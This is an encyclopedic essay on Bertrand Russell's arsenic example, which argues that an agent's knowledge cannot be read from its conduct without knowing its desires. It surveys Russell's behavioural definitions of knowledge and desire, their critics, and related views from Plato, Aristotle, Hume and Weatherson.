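# Inferring What an Agent Knows from What It Does: Russell's Arsenic Example

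## Russell's arsenic example

Russell's arsenic example is a four-sentence argument about inferring what people know from what they do. It appears in chapter VIII of *Philosophy* (1927), the American edition of *An Outline of Philosophy* by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, and begins with the remark that "knowledge is neutral as among different purposes". A person who knows that arsenic is a poison can use that knowledge to avoid it and stay healthy, or to take it and die. Russell therefore concluded that an observer cannot tell from a man's conduct towards arsenic whether he knows it is a poison, unless the observer also knows what the man wants.

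The chapter tries to define knowledge by behaviour, but the same difficulty arises whenever someone has to infer another agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even if they define knowledge differently.

### Belief, desire and conduct

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it, roughly, as the attitude of taking something to be the case. The word doesn't imply doubt, and the believer need not be thinking about the matter at the time. For example, people believe that they have heads. A belief can also be false.

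"Desire", "purpose" and "goal" here all mean whatever an agent is trying to bring about or avoid. "Conduct" means everything an onlooker can observe an agent doing, including talking.

Everyday explanations of action use belief and desire together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. The explanation fails if either the belief or the desire is missing. A different belief and desire could also produce a walk that looks the same to an observer. For example, the person walking might have given up drink, want a glass of milk, and believe that the fridge contains only milk.

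Russell's example has this structure, with only two alternatives on each side. Suppose a man is ill and has arsenic within reach. He acts on what he believes and wants, and nothing else influences him.

| What he wants | What he believes arsenic to be | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To live | A poison | Avoids it |
| To live | A good medicine | Takes it |
| To die | A poison | Takes it |
| To die | A good medicine | Avoids it |

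Any two of belief, desire and action determine the third. If a man wants to live and avoids the arsenic, he believes it is a poison. If he believes it is a poison and takes it, he wants to die. An onlooker who knows both his belief and his desire can predict what he will do.

An onlooker can't tell what a man believes or wants from his conduct alone. A man might avoid arsenic because he wants to live and thinks it is a poison, or because he wants to die and thinks it is a medicine. His avoidance does exclude half of the cases in the table, since he must think that arsenic would work against what he wants. But this tells the onlooker only how his belief and desire fit together.

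This problem is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopping bill. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Anyone who learns the number of oranges can work out the number of apples, but the total alone is not enough to work out both. The arsenic case is similar because it also has one equation with two unknowns.

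The example also has what the same entry calls holist underdetermination, where a hypothesis predicts nothing without other assumptions. The hypothesis that a man believes arsenic is a poison does not predict his conduct by itself, but together with the assumption that he wants to live, it predicts that he will avoid arsenic. If he then takes the arsenic, at least one of the two assumptions was false, but an onlooker cannot tell which from his act.

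Russell allowed that an onlooker can often find out what a man knows by asking him. A man can show that he knows the way from Trafalgar Square to St Pancras by describing it, without walking there. But in a later chapter Russell defined a statement as a form of words that either expresses a belief or aims to create one, and a speaker can aim to create a belief that he does not share. "Arsenic is a good medicine" therefore points to different beliefs depending on whether the speaker wants to inform or mislead. Asking helps only as far as the onlooker has some idea of why the man is answering. The earlier table applies here too, with honesty and deceit in place of life and death.

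### The man who avoids arsenic because he thinks it a medicine

Russell spelled out only the last of the four cases. A man who is tired of life avoids arsenic because somebody has told him that it is a good medicine. Russell concluded that the man's avoidance is evidence that he does not know that arsenic is poisonous.

This is surprising because avoiding a poison seems like a clear sign of knowing that it is one. An onlooker who sees the man leave the arsenic alone will probably suppose, wrongly, that he wants to live and knows what arsenic does. The two mistakes cancel, so the onlooker still correctly expects him to avoid it. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the beliefs and desires it assumes are the right ones.

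The onlooker's mistake would come to light if either the man's desire or his belief changed without the other. Suppose the man recovers his wish to live while he is still ill. He will now reach for the arsenic, because he takes it to be a good medicine. The onlooker will be unable to explain this, having thought all along that the man wanted to live and that he knew the arsenic was poisonous.

A lack of knowledge is also the cleaner example logically, because knowing something requires believing it. Once the man's desire and his avoidance together show that he does not believe arsenic is a poison, it follows that he does not know it is one. Knowledge is harder to infer, because a man who wants to live and avoids arsenic shows at most that he *believes* it is a poison.

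Even that much depends on the table containing only two beliefs. Someone who has never heard of arsenic will usually leave it on the shelf whether he wants to live or to die. Once we include him, we can no longer infer that a man who wants to live and avoids arsenic believes it is a poison, since he may have no view of the matter. Russell's conclusion still holds, because a man who wants to die and leaves the arsenic alone either thinks it is a medicine or has no idea what it is, so he doesn't know that it is a poison. The conclusion would fail if the onlooker misjudged what the man was trying to do. A man who is tired of life may know that arsenic is a poison and still leave it alone for the sake of his family.

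### From belief to knowledge

Knowledge here means at least true belief that the believer does not hold by luck. This definition may be incomplete. *Knowledge as a mental state* (Nagel, 2011) reports that philosophers have looked for a complete list of what must be added to true belief to make knowledge ever since Edmund Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, evidently without success. The arsenic example relies only on the truth condition, which almost no philosopher disputes. If someone knows that arsenic is a poison, then arsenic is a poison, whereas someone could believe it even if it were false.

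An agent's behavior does not reveal whether that condition is met. Nagel describes a woman called Janet who wants to make a call and remembers seeing her phone in her handbag a few moments ago. In one version the phone is there, and she knows it. In the other, a skilled pickpocket has just taken it, so she only believes it is there. Janet reaches into the bag in both versions. Nagel takes a starker case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An American citizen in April 1865 knows that Lincoln is President. When Lincoln is assassinated, her knowledge becomes false belief, though she has heard nothing and would go on saying and doing exactly what she did before.

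The truth condition is easy to miss in the arsenic example because everyone already knows that arsenic is a poison. Onlookers who say "he knows that it is a poison" infer the man's belief from his conduct and desire, but they rely on their own knowledge for the fact that arsenic is poisonous.

One fair objection is that people often credit others with knowledge they lack themselves. A guest who has no idea where the drinks are can still see that the host knows. Nagel regards this as a core feature of how people understand one another, and as a difficulty for the view that an onlooker must first represent the belief as true. But the guest relies on the fact that it is the host's house, and not merely on watching her move about the kitchen. So the guest still needs information besides the host's conduct, even without separately checking where the drinks are.

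An agent may also act successfully on a belief that is true only by luck. Later in the book, Russell treated knowledge as the assertion of something true, conceded that this was not quite adequate because a man may be right by chance, and set the complication aside. Suppose a man avoids arsenic because a fortune-teller warned him against every jar in the cupboard. His belief about the arsenic is true, and if he wants to live he avoids it just as a pharmacist would. Adults hesitate to call this knowledge, but for a while young children do not. Nagel cites a 1978 experiment in which children who could already recognise false beliefs still tended to judge knowledge by success, saying that a person "knew" which box held a treat if he picked the right one, even when he had been out of the room and had nothing to go on.

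Some reject the view that knowledge is belief plus further conditions. Psychologists who study how people understand other minds commonly list knowledge as a mental state in its own right, next to belief and desire. Most philosophers disagree. They argue that knowledge includes a fact about the world, and that a mixture of the mental and the non-mental is not a mental state, just as homicide is not a mental event even though it includes an intention to kill. Williamson is the notable exception, and Nagel sides with him and the psychologists. Williamson holds that knowing is more basic than believing, and that believing something is, roughly, treating it as if one knew it.

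The difference between knowing and merely believing would matter to the onlooker if it affected behavior, and Williamson argues that it sometimes does. In his example, two burglars each truly believe that a house contains a valuable gemstone. One knows it, while the other relies on a false report that the stone is under the bed. After searching thoroughly under the bed, the second burglar will probably give up, but the one who knows will go on to search the other rooms. Hours of dangerous searching therefore suggest knowledge. Critics reply that stubborn or very confident belief would explain the persistence just as well. P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen propose a more exact alternative, rational belief that tends to survive scrutiny. Nagel answers that this is hard to understand except as a rough description of knowledge.

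Nagel has the stronger argument in that last exchange, but the stubborn burglar remains a problem for anyone who wants to prove knowledge from persistence. Desire is also a problem, because the example assumes that both men want the stone equally badly, and a man who is desperate for money may search all night because of a rumour. A longer stretch of conduct gives an onlooker more evidence than a single act. But the onlooker still has to interpret it in light of what the agent wants, and the gemstone may not exist, however long the agent searches.

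### No proof and no evidence

People can use the arsenic example to argue that conduct alone never proves knowledge, or to make the stronger claim that conduct is no evidence of knowledge. Russell's statement that an onlooker "cannot judge" from conduct alone could mean either, and it is easy to argue for the weaker claim but conclude the stronger one.

The table shows that avoidance is consistent with two opposite beliefs, so it cannot prove that the agent holds either one. Knowledge is even harder to prove, because the belief must also be true, and not just by luck. But avoidance could still be evidence of what the agent believes or knows. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan criticizes the same move from "no proof" to "no evidence" in arguments about scientific theories. He grants that indefinitely many conflicting theories logically entail any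 finite body of evidence, but argues that this shows only that deductive logic cannot single out the true one. The theories may still differ in how well they are supported and how reasonable they are to accept. He thinks that people who conclude otherwise are treating whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable.

The same goes for the man and the arsenic. Two rows of the table fit his avoidance, but most people want to live, and an onlooker who knows this has a reason to favour the row in which the man thinks arsenic is poisonous. That reason can be overridden, and in Russell's case it leads to the wrong answer, but it is still a reason. If the onlooker considers a wish to live and a wish to die equally likely, whatever the man believes, his avoidance favours neither belief. How much an onlooker can infer from conduct therefore depends on what the onlooker already knows.

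Russell called the tired man's avoidance "evidence", given the desire, so he did not hold the no-evidence claim. In a later chapter he wrote that an observer infers a person's beliefs from their acts, and that this process may be as elaborate as discovering Kepler's laws from the motions of the planets. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from many sightings and could not have done it from one.

The comparison with planets is encouraging, but planets do not have desires. To infer what the man believes from his conduct, an onlooker must also know what he wants. If the onlooker tries to infer that from conduct too, he faces the same problem in reverse, because conduct reveals desire only to someone who already knows the belief. Whether the no-evidence claim is true depends on whether there is a way to break this circle.

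## Russell's definition of knowledge by behaviour

The theory behind the arsenic example may break the circle. Russell defined desire by observable movements, without mentioning belief. He then defined knowledge by how well those movements bring the agent to what it desires. If both definitions work, an onlooker can learn what a man wants by seeing what ends his activity, and what he knows by seeing how directly he gets there.

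Russell gave his reasons for judging from the outside what someone wants or knows in notes he wrote in prison in 1918. Nicholas Griffin discusses these notes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (2015). People who watch animals say that the animals want or know things, and they have only behaviour to go on. Russell thought it simplest to define wanting and knowing as the kinds of behaviour that make people say so. He also distrusted what people report about themselves, and in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) he gave the example of punishment. People feel an impulse to hurt those they hate, so they come to believe that their enemies are wicked and that punishment will reform them. They would sincerely deny wanting to cause pain, and an onlooker who watches what they do may understand their motives better than they do.

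These views brought Russell close to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies only observable responses, which he knew mainly from the work of John B. Watson. He never fully adopted it, and he kept images and feelings in his account because, as Griffin puts it, he thought their existence too evident to deny.

### Accuracy and purpose

In Lecture XIII of *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell treated a person as an instrument that responds to its surroundings, like a thermometer. He thought such responses show knowledge when they are both accurate and appropriate, but the two can conflict. A man with a tiger behind him would get more accurate information by turning to look at it, but running would be more appropriate.

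In Russell's account, an accurate instrument gives different responses when, and only when, the things it responds to differ in relevant ways. He illustrated this with two boys. One says "four" when asked what twice two is, which looks like knowledge until he gives the same answer for twice three and twice four. He is like a weathercock stuck pointing north-east. The other also says "four" at first, but when asked the same question every day at breakfast, he answers five, six or seven at random. He is like a weathercock that spins when the wind has not changed.

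Russell accepted that what is relevant depends partly on what an instrument is for. A weathercock should respond to the wind's direction and ignore its strength, because people put it up to learn the direction. But that purpose belongs to the people who use the weathercock, and Russell went on to argue that knowledge requires a purpose of one's own.

Russell's example was a calculating machine that can instantly and correctly multiply 34,521 by 19,987. People do not say that the machine knows the answer, and his explanation was that it has no purpose of its own in giving it. Similarly, a carrier pigeon flying home knows the way, but a stone rolling downhill does not know the way to the valley.

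He then imagined two people, one of whom believes whatever the other disbelieves. If one is always right, the other is always wrong, yet both are equally sensitive to the world. Likewise, a thermometer that fell in warm weather and rose in cold would be as informative as an ordinary one. An onlooker could see the man who is always wrong soon come to a bad end, because his responses, though they vary with the facts as reliably as anybody's, do not get him what he wants.

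Purpose matters even when people are only answering questions. Russell observed that if someone aims to deceive, the falsehood of their answers is the evidence of knowledge. One false answer is weak evidence, since people who know nothing also give false answers. But someone who was guessing would get ten yes-or-no questions wrong in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so ten wrong answers very probably depend on the facts. They could come from a liar who knows all ten answers, or from Russell's man who is always wrong and is answering honestly. Because both give the same answers, an onlooker could distinguish them only by their purposes.

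### Belief as a feature of behaviour

Five years later Russell took the same outside view of belief. In *Theory of Knowledge* (1926), an article for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, he argued that a belief has causal importance only if it is a characteristic of behaviour. In one example, a man sets out to visit a friend by the usual route and finds that the friend has moved. He says he thought the friend still lived there, but he probably had no such thought on the way and was just following habit. Similarly, people caught in a shower put up their umbrellas whether or not they tell themselves that it is raining.

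These examples do not show that belief is only behaviour, because even before the man sets out, he must differ internally from someone who has heard about the move.

Russell wrote in the article that when an action succeeds, the relevant beliefs are true, and when it fails, at least one of them is false. Because a single action usually involves several beliefs, he advised an onlooker to vary the environment to separate them. The visitor, for instance, believes that his friend lives in a certain house and that a certain street leads to it. If workmen close the street and he finds another way to the same door, he has a belief about where his friend lives and is not just following a familiar street. If he goes home instead, he may never have had that belief, or he may have decided that the visit was not worth the longer walk. Varying the environment therefore separates a man's beliefs only if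 he wants the same thing throughout.

Russell thought that we use language to do this for human beings, and that it would be very difficult to do for animals that cannot speak. But he did not treat words as infallible, since churchgoers say every Sunday that they are miserable sinners while thinking very well of themselves.

### The quickest route to what the agent wants

By 1927 Russell had made desire part of the definition of knowledge. The chapter that contains the arsenic example begins with a minimal sense of knowledge, in which a thermometer "knows" the temperature by reacting to it. Knowledge in a fuller sense requires learning, and Russell's model for that was a rat in a maze.

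Russell defined the rat's knowledge of the way by what an onlooker can observe, and he rejected the word "advantageous". The rat is violently active until it reaches the food, and then it eats. Over many trials it drops the movements that do not lead to the food. The arsenic example gives a good reason to leave advantage out of the definition, because a man can use what he knows to kill himself.

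The definition starts with desire. A hungry animal moves about restlessly until it finds food and eats, and Russell said that it desires food because food ends the restlessness. *The Analysis of Mind* had already put this in technical terms. A "behaviour-cycle" is a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, and the animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts. Najjar points out in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"* (1987–88) that the theory is the same in both books.

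For Russell, a response shows knowledge if it leads by the quickest or easiest route to what the animal desires. Such knowledge comes in degrees, which he measured by dividing a rat's time on its first trial by its time now. A rat that needed ten minutes at first and now needs two would score five. The score does not measure knowledge alone, since a hungrier rat may also run faster.

Russell's human example was a stranger who sat next to him on a bus in Whitehall, London's government district. The man asked what street they were in and then what a certain building was. When Russell told him it was the Foreign Office, he replied that he thought the Foreign Office was in Downing Street. He had been a British consul in South America and was in London for the first time. Russell concluded that the man knew where the Foreign Office was for the purpose of sending it a letter, but not for the purpose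 of walking there.

A simpler description is that the consul knew the building's address but not what it looked like or how to reach it, and this was true whatever he was trying to do. His purpose affected only which facts would have helped him. This description also fits better with Russell's remark that knowledge is neutral between purposes, which is hard to accept if a change of purpose alone can create or destroy knowledge.

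### Whether the definitions are circular

Russell called knowledge and desire "correlative". He defined knowledge in terms of desire, but desire only in terms of restless movement and what ends it. An onlooker can therefore avoid the circle of inferring knowledge from desire and desire from knowledge, if they can apply the definition of desire without relying on what the agent believes.

One of Russell's own examples makes this doubtful. A pike kept bumping its nose on a glass partition as it tried to reach the minnows on the other side, and gave up after six weeks. It evidently wanted the minnows, but its activity ended without its reaching them, and bumping into glass does not tend to catch minnows. An onlooker can identify the pike's desire only by allowing for its mistake, which requires some idea of what the pike took to be true.

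Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the definition of desire with the example of a man who wants to eat an apple until a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite. If the object of a desire is whatever ends it, then the man wanted the punch.

In *Wittgenstein*, Anthony Kenny explains the argument behind this example. Russell's account needs a desire, an event, and a further event, such as a feeling of relief, to show that the person got what they desired. Wittgenstein thought the desire and its object were enough, because a desire for an apple is a desire *for an apple* before anything else happens. He made the same point about orders. Someone who gives an order may be pleased by what the other person then does, even if that person did not carry out the order.

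Russell could reply that the punch interrupts the behaviour-cycle and so is not its purpose. But then the onlooker must be able to tell an interruption from a completion. In *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), Kenny argued that this makes Russell's definition "wholly unusable". If one behaviour-cycle can interrupt another, the onlooker must identify the interrupting cycle before the one it interrupts. Identifying the interrupting cycle raises the same problem, and so on without end.

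Griffin thinks Kenny's argument requires slightly too much, because the onlooker needs to see only where the new cycle starts, not its purpose. But he argues that the onlooker cannot tell even that from behaviour. Suppose a woman goes to a fruit bowl for a banana, finds none, and eats an apple. She has changed her goal, but she looks just like someone who wanted an apple all along.

Griffin also considers a repair that defines the purpose of a behaviour-cycle as the result that usually ends cycles of that kind. Looking for apples does not usually end with a punch, so the punch would not count as its purpose. However, the onlooker must first know which behaviour counts as looking for apples, and the definition was supposed to settle that. The repair also gives the wrong answer for people who usually fail. It implies that an incompetent police force that rarely catches criminals wants them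 to escape. Nobody has ever built a perpetual motion machine, so statistics about the results of trying could not show that anyone wanted to build one.

Griffin is puzzled because Russell had used much the same argument in 1913 against the American philosopher William James. James held, roughly, that an idea of a thing amounts to knowledge of it if the idea can lead to the thing. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and falling into a coal-cellar where the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog without having known where it was. The example works just as well against Russell's own 1927 definition, since the coal-cellar may have been the quickest route to the dog.

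The definition of desire also fails to distinguish the man who takes arsenic because he wants to die from the man who takes it because he thinks it is a good medicine. Both behaviour-cycles end in death. Russell counted death as an interruption, which is correct only for the man who wanted to get well. Griffin makes an exception for suicide, but an onlooker can apply it only after finding out which man wanted to die.

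Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), tries to rescue part of Russell's view. He points out that a desire can stop without being satisfied or fulfilled, as it does after the punch. Satisfaction is the relief a person gets by acting on the desire, while fulfilment occurs when what the person wanted comes about. Annie may get the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or get a cheese sandwich and be content. The punch refutes the view that people want whatever stops their desire, but Russell could require that the relief come from the agent's own behaviour, which the punch does not satisfy.

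Even so, Baumann sides with Wittgenstein on the main question, holding that Annie wants whatever would fulfil her desire, even if something else would satisfy her better. He also thinks Russell's definitions are harmfully circular. An onlooker has to know what counts as a behaviour-cycle to know what counts as an accident, so Russell cannot use accidents to define a behaviour-cycle. Circular definitions are often harmless for ordinary words, but these terms are largely technical, so defining them by one another explains very little.

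Baumann's reconciliation concerns what people believe about their own desires. It would be very odd for someone to say that she wants an apple but that it will not satisfy her in any way. He concludes that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes getting it would be satisfying, even though getting it may not satisfy the desire.

This seems right for the desire for apples, but less obviously right for a man's desire that his children prosper after his death, since he will not be there to feel satisfied. Baumann could reply that "satisfying" includes whatever is worth choosing, but that would mostly abandon Russell's idea that desire is a push away from discomfort. The reconciliation is also of limited use to an onlooker, because it connects a person's beliefs about her desires with her other beliefs, and the onlooker does not yet know any of them.

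### Knowledge that nobody uses

Russell accepted that his 1927 definition rules out purely contemplative knowledge, because it ties all knowledge to the satisfaction of desire. According to Griffin, he had already admitted in 1918 that abstract knowledge with no effect on behaviour seemed to be a problem for behaviourism.

Russell argued in 1927 that most knowledge is like the contents of a cookery book, which people follow when the occasion arises and otherwise ignore. Someone who knows that Columbus crossed the ocean in 1492 can use the date to pass an examination. Since any piece of knowledge may prove useful, people gradually come to want knowledge in general. Russell compared a learned man who is helpless in practical affairs to a miser, because both have become absorbed in a means to an end.

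This answer works only if knowledge is a capacity. Russell defined knowledge in terms of the responses an agent actually makes, but he also described it as the capacity to choose the right means to an end. A cook can have the capacity to choose the right means of making a soufflé without ever making one.

The independent researcher Alex Flint met the same difficulty in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* while looking for a definition of knowledge in terms of physics. Flint started from the idea that knowledge is whatever brings about effective goal-directed action, and proposed a test for it. An agent spends some time in one environment and is then moved without warning to another. If it does worse there than it would have done by starting there, it was relying on something it had learned about the old environment.

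A go-kart that uses a camera to plan for a right-hand turn will do badly if the turn suddenly becomes a left-hand one. A cruder go-kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, is unaffected by the switch. This is still true if the crude go-kart carries a hard drive that records everything but that it never consults. Flint was satisfied with these results but found a case where the test fails. A ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, yet Flint thought it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge.

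One reader replied that people count the map as knowledge because they expect someone will be able to read it. Another objected that the go-kart's hard drive should then count too, since somebody could retrieve the recordings and study them. The second reader wanted to distinguish how much knowledge an object contains from how easily a particular agent can extract it.

Another proposal, from a reader, was to define knowledge relative to an agent. A parchment would hold knowledge about a coastline for a navigator to the extent that the navigator could adjust to the coastline by looking only at the parchment. The reader saw a problem with this definition, since a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for the parchment and would need different goals before it affected what he did.

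Part of the difficulty comes from treating the map itself as knowledge. If knowledge is a kind of true belief, the people who drew the map had it, whether or not they lived to use it. An onlooker on board could even have inferred their knowledge from their conduct, since drawing a map is conduct too. But the onlooker would have needed to know that the crew were trying to draw the coast accurately, and not to wreck later ships with a false map.

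## Whether the same knowledge serves opposite purposes

The arsenic example depends on Russell's remark that knowledge is neutral between purposes, but not on his definitions of knowledge and desire. Suppose nobody who believed arsenic was a poison could want to die. Then anyone who took it would have to think it was a medicine, and an onlooker could tell what they believed from their conduct alone.

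People who call knowledge neutral may mean that knowing a fact does not give anyone a purpose. They may also mean that people keep their knowledge when their purposes change, or that a fact is as useful for one purpose as for the opposite one. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### The expert liar and the doctor who harms

Plato's *Hippias Minor* contains an early argument that the same knowledge can serve opposite purposes. Hippias, a travelling teacher, says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that truthful men and liars are opposites. Socrates replies with an example from arithmetic. Hippias is better than anyone else at saying what three times seven hundred is, but he is also the best at giving a wrong answer, because an ignorant man who wants to lie may say the right number by accident. Socrates concludes that the same man is both truthful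 and false about numbers, and he says the same of geometry and astronomy.

Multiplication is a poor example, since there are so many wrong answers that an ignorant liar will seldom give the right one by accident. The argument works better for yes-or-no questions, where it supports Russell's remark that a deceiver's false answers are evidence of knowledge. Socrates is also too quick to infer that someone who can lie is a liar, since Hippias could be better than anyone at lying about sums and never do it.

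Socrates then argues that people who do badly on purpose are better at what they do than people who can't help it. This is true of a runner who runs slowly and an archer who misses, and a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. But if justice is also a kind of power or knowledge, then the man who does wrong on purpose must be the good man, "if there be such a man". Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either.

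In *Metaphysics Book 9*, Aristotle explained how the same knowledge can have opposite results. Heat can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease, because anyone who understands what health is also understands what it is to lack it. A hot object must heat anything it meets that can be heated. If medicine worked this way, a doctor would make the patient well and ill at the same time, so Aristotle concluded that something else, desire or will, must decide between the two results. A doctor who decisively wants one of them, and has a suitable patient, will produce it. In Russell's table, too, the same knowledge can lead to either of two actions, depending on what the agent desires.

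Aristotle did not treat health and disease as equal results of medicine, however. Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, explains that for Aristotle a doctor understands health directly, and disease only as the absence of health. Medicine therefore acts according to its nature when it produces health and against its nature when it produces disease, even when the patient would be better off ill.

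An onlooker cannot infer from this what a particular doctor wants. Baker notes that someone can have the art of medicine without intending to heal anyone, whereas moral virtue disposes people towards the good. That difference suggests a solution to the puzzle about justice. If being just includes wanting to act justly, then a man who does wrong on purpose is not just, however much he knows.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

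The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but that only passions, such as desires and aversions, move people to act. On this view, learning that arsenic kills does not by itself move anyone to take it or avoid it.

Many philosophers now explain the division by saying that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". They trace the idea to a story by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) discusses at length. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A belief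 is supposed to be like the detective's list, which should fit the world, and a desire like the shopper's list, which the world should be made to fit.

If no mental state could have both directions of fit, no belief could supply its own motive. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to show that no state can have both by defining the directions as tendencies. Roughly, when a person perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. Smith reasoned that no state can tend both to disappear and to persist in the same circumstances.

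Frost points out a gap in this argument. Smith defines a desire as a state that persists despite contrary perceptions and disposes someone to act, but only the persistence conflicts with his definition of belief. A state could therefore disappear when someone has contrary perceptions, as a belief does, and still dispose them to act, as a desire does. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". Frost also gives counterexamples to both definitions. A desire for one's car to be red now tends to fade when one sees that it isn't red, while a belief in a friend's innocence can survive strong signs of guilt.

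Frost concludes that the idea of direction of fit is hopeless. This seems too strong if we only want to tell beliefs from desires. Frost requires a theory of direction of fit to make the two directions mirror images, but beliefs and desires can differ without mirroring each other. Frost's objection to Smith is a good one, though. The definitions do not rule out beliefs that motivate people by themselves, so we have to consider whether there are any.

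### Moral beliefs that move people to act

Moral beliefs are the most plausible candidates for knowledge that cannot serve opposite purposes. Suppose a nurse knows that it would be wrong to poison a patient. If this knowledge by itself moves her to leave the arsenic alone, then anyone who has it must have some desire not to poison the patient.

A follower of Hume would reply that the nurse's knowledge moves her only because she also wants to do what is right. Exhausted or depressed people can judge that they ought to do something and feel no inclination to do it. A malicious person could use moral knowledge to choose the worst available act, much as Hippias could use arithmetic to give wrong answers.

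The other side can answer that a malicious person knows only what other people *call* wrong, and that anyone who really understood why it was wrong would feel at least some reluctance. This claim is hard to test, because its defenders can say that anyone who feels no reluctance doesn't really understand. Even if the claim is true, the nurse might still use the arsenic, because a stronger desire could overcome her reluctance.

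The arsenic example avoids this dispute because it is not about a moral belief. It also doesn't depend on the word "poison", which may seem to contain a warning because people mostly use it for things they want to avoid. Russell could have said instead that arsenic kills people who swallow it. A man who wanted to die could believe that as easily as a man who wanted to live.

### Knowledge that depends on what is at stake

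Someone planning a dinner may have good evidence that a friend is not allergic to peanuts, but not good enough to rely on when choosing what to cook, because a mistake could kill the friend. Brian Weatherson (2024) uses this example in *Knowledge* to introduce his view that how certain people must be to know something depends on their interests. If he is right, people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything or getting new evidence.

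His main argument, in the chapter *Interests*, uses a game. Anisa has read in a reliable history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, and she believes it. She is shown two sentences, "Two plus two equals four" in red and "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415" in blue. She must choose a colour and say whether that sentence is true, and she wins $50 if she is right. She chooses blue, says it is true, and wins.

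Weatherson thinks Anisa was irrational to choose blue. Even good books and vivid memories are sometimes wrong, and she could have won the same $50 by choosing red, which relied only on two plus two. But if she knew the date of the battle, she knew that blue would pay just as much as red, so it is hard to see why choosing it was a mistake. Weatherson explains this by saying that she knew the date when she was reading but did not know it while she was playing.

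He gives a formula for simple choices between a safe option and a risky one that pays off only if a proposition *p* is true. Pr(*p*) is the probability of *p* on the person's evidence. *G* is what she gains by taking the risk if *p* is true, and *L* is what she loses by taking it if *p* is false. The risk is worth taking only if:

Pr(*p*) / (1 − Pr(*p*)) > *L* / *G*

If the risk is not worth taking, she does not know *p*.

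In another of his examples, Darja can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination, and she is allowed to look it up first. Suppose she would pay ten cents to avoid looking it up. By answering from memory, she gains ten cents if she is right and loses $49.90 if she is wrong. She should do this only if the odds that she is right are better than 499 to 1, a probability above 0.998. If her evidence makes the date 0.99 probable, Weatherson's view implies that she does not know it. If she would pay a dollar to avoid looking it up, the odds would need to be only 49 to 1, and 0.99 would be enough. Weatherson therefore thinks that knowledge disappears at long odds, even if the sums are small, whereas earlier writers thought that it disappears when the stakes are high.

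What the person wants matters too. Weatherson notes that if Anisa did not care about money at all, she would have no reason to prefer red. On his view, then, if two players had read the same book and remembered it equally well, one could still lack knowledge that the other has, only because she wants the $50 and the other does not.

Suppose a reliable friend tells a cook and a rat-catcher that a certain jar contains arsenic. The cook throws the jar away, which would be sensible even if the friend were probably wrong. The rat-catcher will lose a contract if the powder is harmless, and he can check by glancing at the label, so he shouldn't rely on the friend's word alone. Weatherson's view therefore implies that the cook may know the jar contains arsenic while the rat-catcher does not, even though they have the same evidence.

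Weatherson describes three other responses to Anisa's case:

- Sceptics say that she never knew the date, because she was always in a better position to know that two plus two is four.
- "Epistemicists" say that she knows the date throughout and that choosing blue is rational.
- The "orthodox" view is that she knows the date throughout but that choosing blue is irrational.

He thinks most philosophers who write about such cases hold the orthodox view. A drawback of that view is its implication that it can be irrational for people to do what they know will have the best result. His own view also has a drawback, because it implies that offering people a bet can make them lose knowledge, and presumably that withdrawing the offer can restore it.

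Defenders of the orthodox view could say that Anisa should choose red because her evidence makes the arithmetic more probable than the date. Weatherson replies that red would still be the only rational choice if the blue sentence said that thirteen times seventeen equals 221, which also has a probability of one. This is a good reply if he is right about the choice, but it also means that his formula is incomplete, and he accepts that it is a simplification.

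Whichever view is correct, Anisa still *believes* that the battle took place in 1415, which is why she is willing to choose blue. If Weatherson is right, knowledge is not neutral between purposes, but Russell's conclusion about onlookers becomes stronger, because even after inferring the agent's belief, they would need to know what the agent wants before they could judge whether the belief is knowledge.

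### Knowledge that works for only one purpose

An agent may also be able to use what it knows for one purpose but not another. In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley argues that nonhuman animals can have reasons for action that are tied to a particular context, without having full conceptual abilities. She says they can occupy "islands of practical rationality". A monkey might, for example, never eat a certain poisonous berry, but be unable to use what it knows about the berry for anything else, such as harming a rival.

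One reply is that the monkey knows not to eat the berry but does not know that it is poisonous. Similarly, if a typist can hit the right keys without looking yet cannot draw the keyboard, we might say that she knows how to type but not where the letters are. However, if knowing a fact requires being able to use it for any purpose, then neutrality is true by definition, and we learn nothing about monkeys or typists from it.

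Some agents have knowledge that is tied to a particular purpose. There may be no good reason to distinguish the monkey's belief that the berry is dangerous from its desire to stay healthy. The monkey may have a single tendency to leave the berry alone. The arsenic problem would not arise then, because it requires a belief and a desire that can vary separately.

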